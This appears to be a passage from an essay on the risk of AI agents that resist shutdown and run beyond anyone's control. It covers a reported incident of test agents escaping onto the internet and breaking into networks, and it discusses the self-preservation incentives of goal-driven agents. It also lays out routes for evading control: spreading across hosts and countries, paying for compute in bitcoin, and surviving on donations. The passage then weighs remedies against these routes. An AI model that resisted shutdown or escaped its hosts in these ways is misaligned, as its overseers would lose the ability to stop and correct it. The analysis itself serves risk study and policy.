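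Good intentions would not necessarily help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and each relies on personal judgment, the action will happen more often than it should, even if every member cares only about the common good. With 2,000 builders, the one who most overestimates the benefits of a free AI decides for all of them. The other 1,999 can't prevent this by holding back, and the builder can't reverse it once other people have copied the file.

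But a resistant derivative becomes hard to stop only if someone also runs it on infrastructure that no single person controls. If each release had a 5% chance of running on such infrastructure, the 86% in the original example would drop to just under 10%. So a resistant derivative will probably exist, but one that is also hard to stop is much less likely.

### Why someone might build one, and whether it would matter

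Qu and colleagues think developers have good commercial reasons to build self-sovereign agents. A developer whose agent earns money on other companies' platforms can lose all of that income when one of them suspends an account, limits access or changes its rules, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer investment. They add that some developers don't need a profit, and cite Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free software project GNU as experiments that people released without expecting one.

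The commercial argument is persuasive for infrastructure that resists shutdown, but weak for models that do. A developer who wants his agent to survive a ban by X or Amazon still wants it to obey him. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and pays the developer a share of any surplus. That developer would not want a model that might decide to stop paying. Their analysis assumes that agents follow instructions and keep the goals their developers gave them. The incentive they identify would produce many agents that outsiders can't stop, but few that are themselves unwilling to stop.

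The non-commercial argument does apply to the model. A person who releases an agent as an experiment and gives up all control has nothing to lose if it stops obeying them. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter everyone either, since a person could release the agent anonymously.

Qu and colleagues also reject the idea that rare agents would be insignificant. Early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) looked marginal but had lasting effects, and even a few agents that support and copy themselves could have a large influence. They are right that this can happen, but they picked examples that turned out to matter. Plenty of early malware infected a few machines and disappeared. Whether a resistant agent would have lasting effects depends on what it can do, what it costs to run and who will host it.

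Agents' 2.5% success rate on freelance jobs is reassuring but out of date. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent only needs to earn more than it spends on some narrow task, perhaps only now and then, even if it is bad at most work. That seems correct, and it means that limited ability delays such agents but doesn't permanently prevent them.

Running costs are an even weaker obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the cost of renting hardware for capable open-weight models at between $1 and $8 an hour, depending on the model. At $1 an hour, the most that Axelrod's wallet ever held ($2,244) would have lasted about three months, while the $114,072 in the wallet of Spore.fun's original agent would have lasted 13 years. A resistant agent might not need to earn anything, because 75 admirers giving $10 a month could cover the $1 rate. People who want AI to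 be free for its own sake are the kind of people who might donate.

The best reply is that agents depend on hosts. As Allen and colleagues noted, a wallet doesn't protect an agent from whoever runs its servers. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries, so central control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. Their number still matters a good deal, because people can deal with a handful of agents in ways that wouldn't work for a million.

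In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's networks without anyone's approval. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls them rogue but not sovereign, because they ran on OpenAI's machines throughout and made no attempt to copy their weights or find other computers. Since they still depended on a host, somebody could have stopped them by cutting the power. The essay predicts that this will change, probably soon, and argues that a capable agent with a long-term goal may protect its access to money and computers because it needs them to reach that goal.

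If so, the 2,000 builders are not the only source of agents that resist shutdown, because a model that nobody has deliberately altered could also resist if its goal and prompt reward staying online. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation might believe it had shut down its agents while copies kept running elsewhere. Nobody could enforce the shutdown in an open network where no party has authority over the whole, and the deploying organisation's safeguards would have little effect there.

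### Remedies for each kind of demand

Disclosure rules for tokens would help most if the demand was speculative. Sellers would find it harder to pass off a persona as a free being if they had to state who holds the wallet's key, who writes the prompt, which model the agent uses and who can switch it off. The rules would mainly protect buyers' money, because speculation poses little threat to training AI to accept shutdown. They could also backfire if sellers competed to prove that nobody controlled their agents. It would be better to require each seller to name someone who can stop the agent, and to warn buyers of a defect if nobody can.

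Shared stop powers suit buyers who want protection, but the example of the 40 depositors suggests that a switch alone isn't enough. The simplest improvement is to have the agent stop unless enough depositors renew it every year. If they die or lose interest, it pays out what it can and shuts down. Nobody has to prove that an owner is dead, a requirement that started most of the trouble in Hu and Fangting's story. Careless depositors will sometimes let a good agent shut down, but as long as they can restart it, that is a smaller mistake than leaving it running with nobody in charge.

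People who want free agents would avoid both measures, so any remedy has to work without their cooperation. Tamper-resistant weights would be the most direct remedy, but nobody yet knows how to make them work for a habit like accepting shutdown. If tamper resistance made each builder ten times less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one resistant derivative in the original example would fall from 86% to 18%. With 10,000 builders, the chance would still be 63%.

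Model hubs such as Hugging Face could remove derivatives that resist shutdown, or at least label them. 10a Labs' findings suggest that removal at the source would achieve little, because other people will already have copied the file. After Hugging Face took down one account with 936 compressed uncensored models, copies stayed in circulation. But three accounts had made about half of all the compressed copies, and Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications built on uncensored models. If the people running a few busy accounts and one or two popular programs declined to carry a resistant model, most users would never come across it. The typical copy in use would then still accept shutdown, though this would do almost nothing about the least compliant copy.

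Rules for hosts could cover that copy when it runs. They could require a host to know whom to contact about each long-running agent, and to shut the agent down when nobody answers. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated buying and requiring proof that a person is involved at sensitive points. These measures would be useful even if some hosts didn't comply. An agent that starts three new copies a week will spread if hosts remove two a week, but die out if they remove four. But some services already sell computing for cryptocurrency without asking for an account, as Hu and Long note, and strict rules elsewhere would send them more customers. Identity checks would also burden many people who only want privacy.

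Another way to intervene is through an agent's money. Qu and colleagues propose letting authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, while people who helped to deploy it or profited from it remain liable for the harm it does. They warn that full legal personhood, which Ayrey wants for Truth Terminal one day, could let people shift the blame onto an agent. Hu and Fangting mention that companies can already freeze the stablecoins they issue, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. An agent could avoid this by keeping its savings in bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would still have to find a host that accepted bitcoin.
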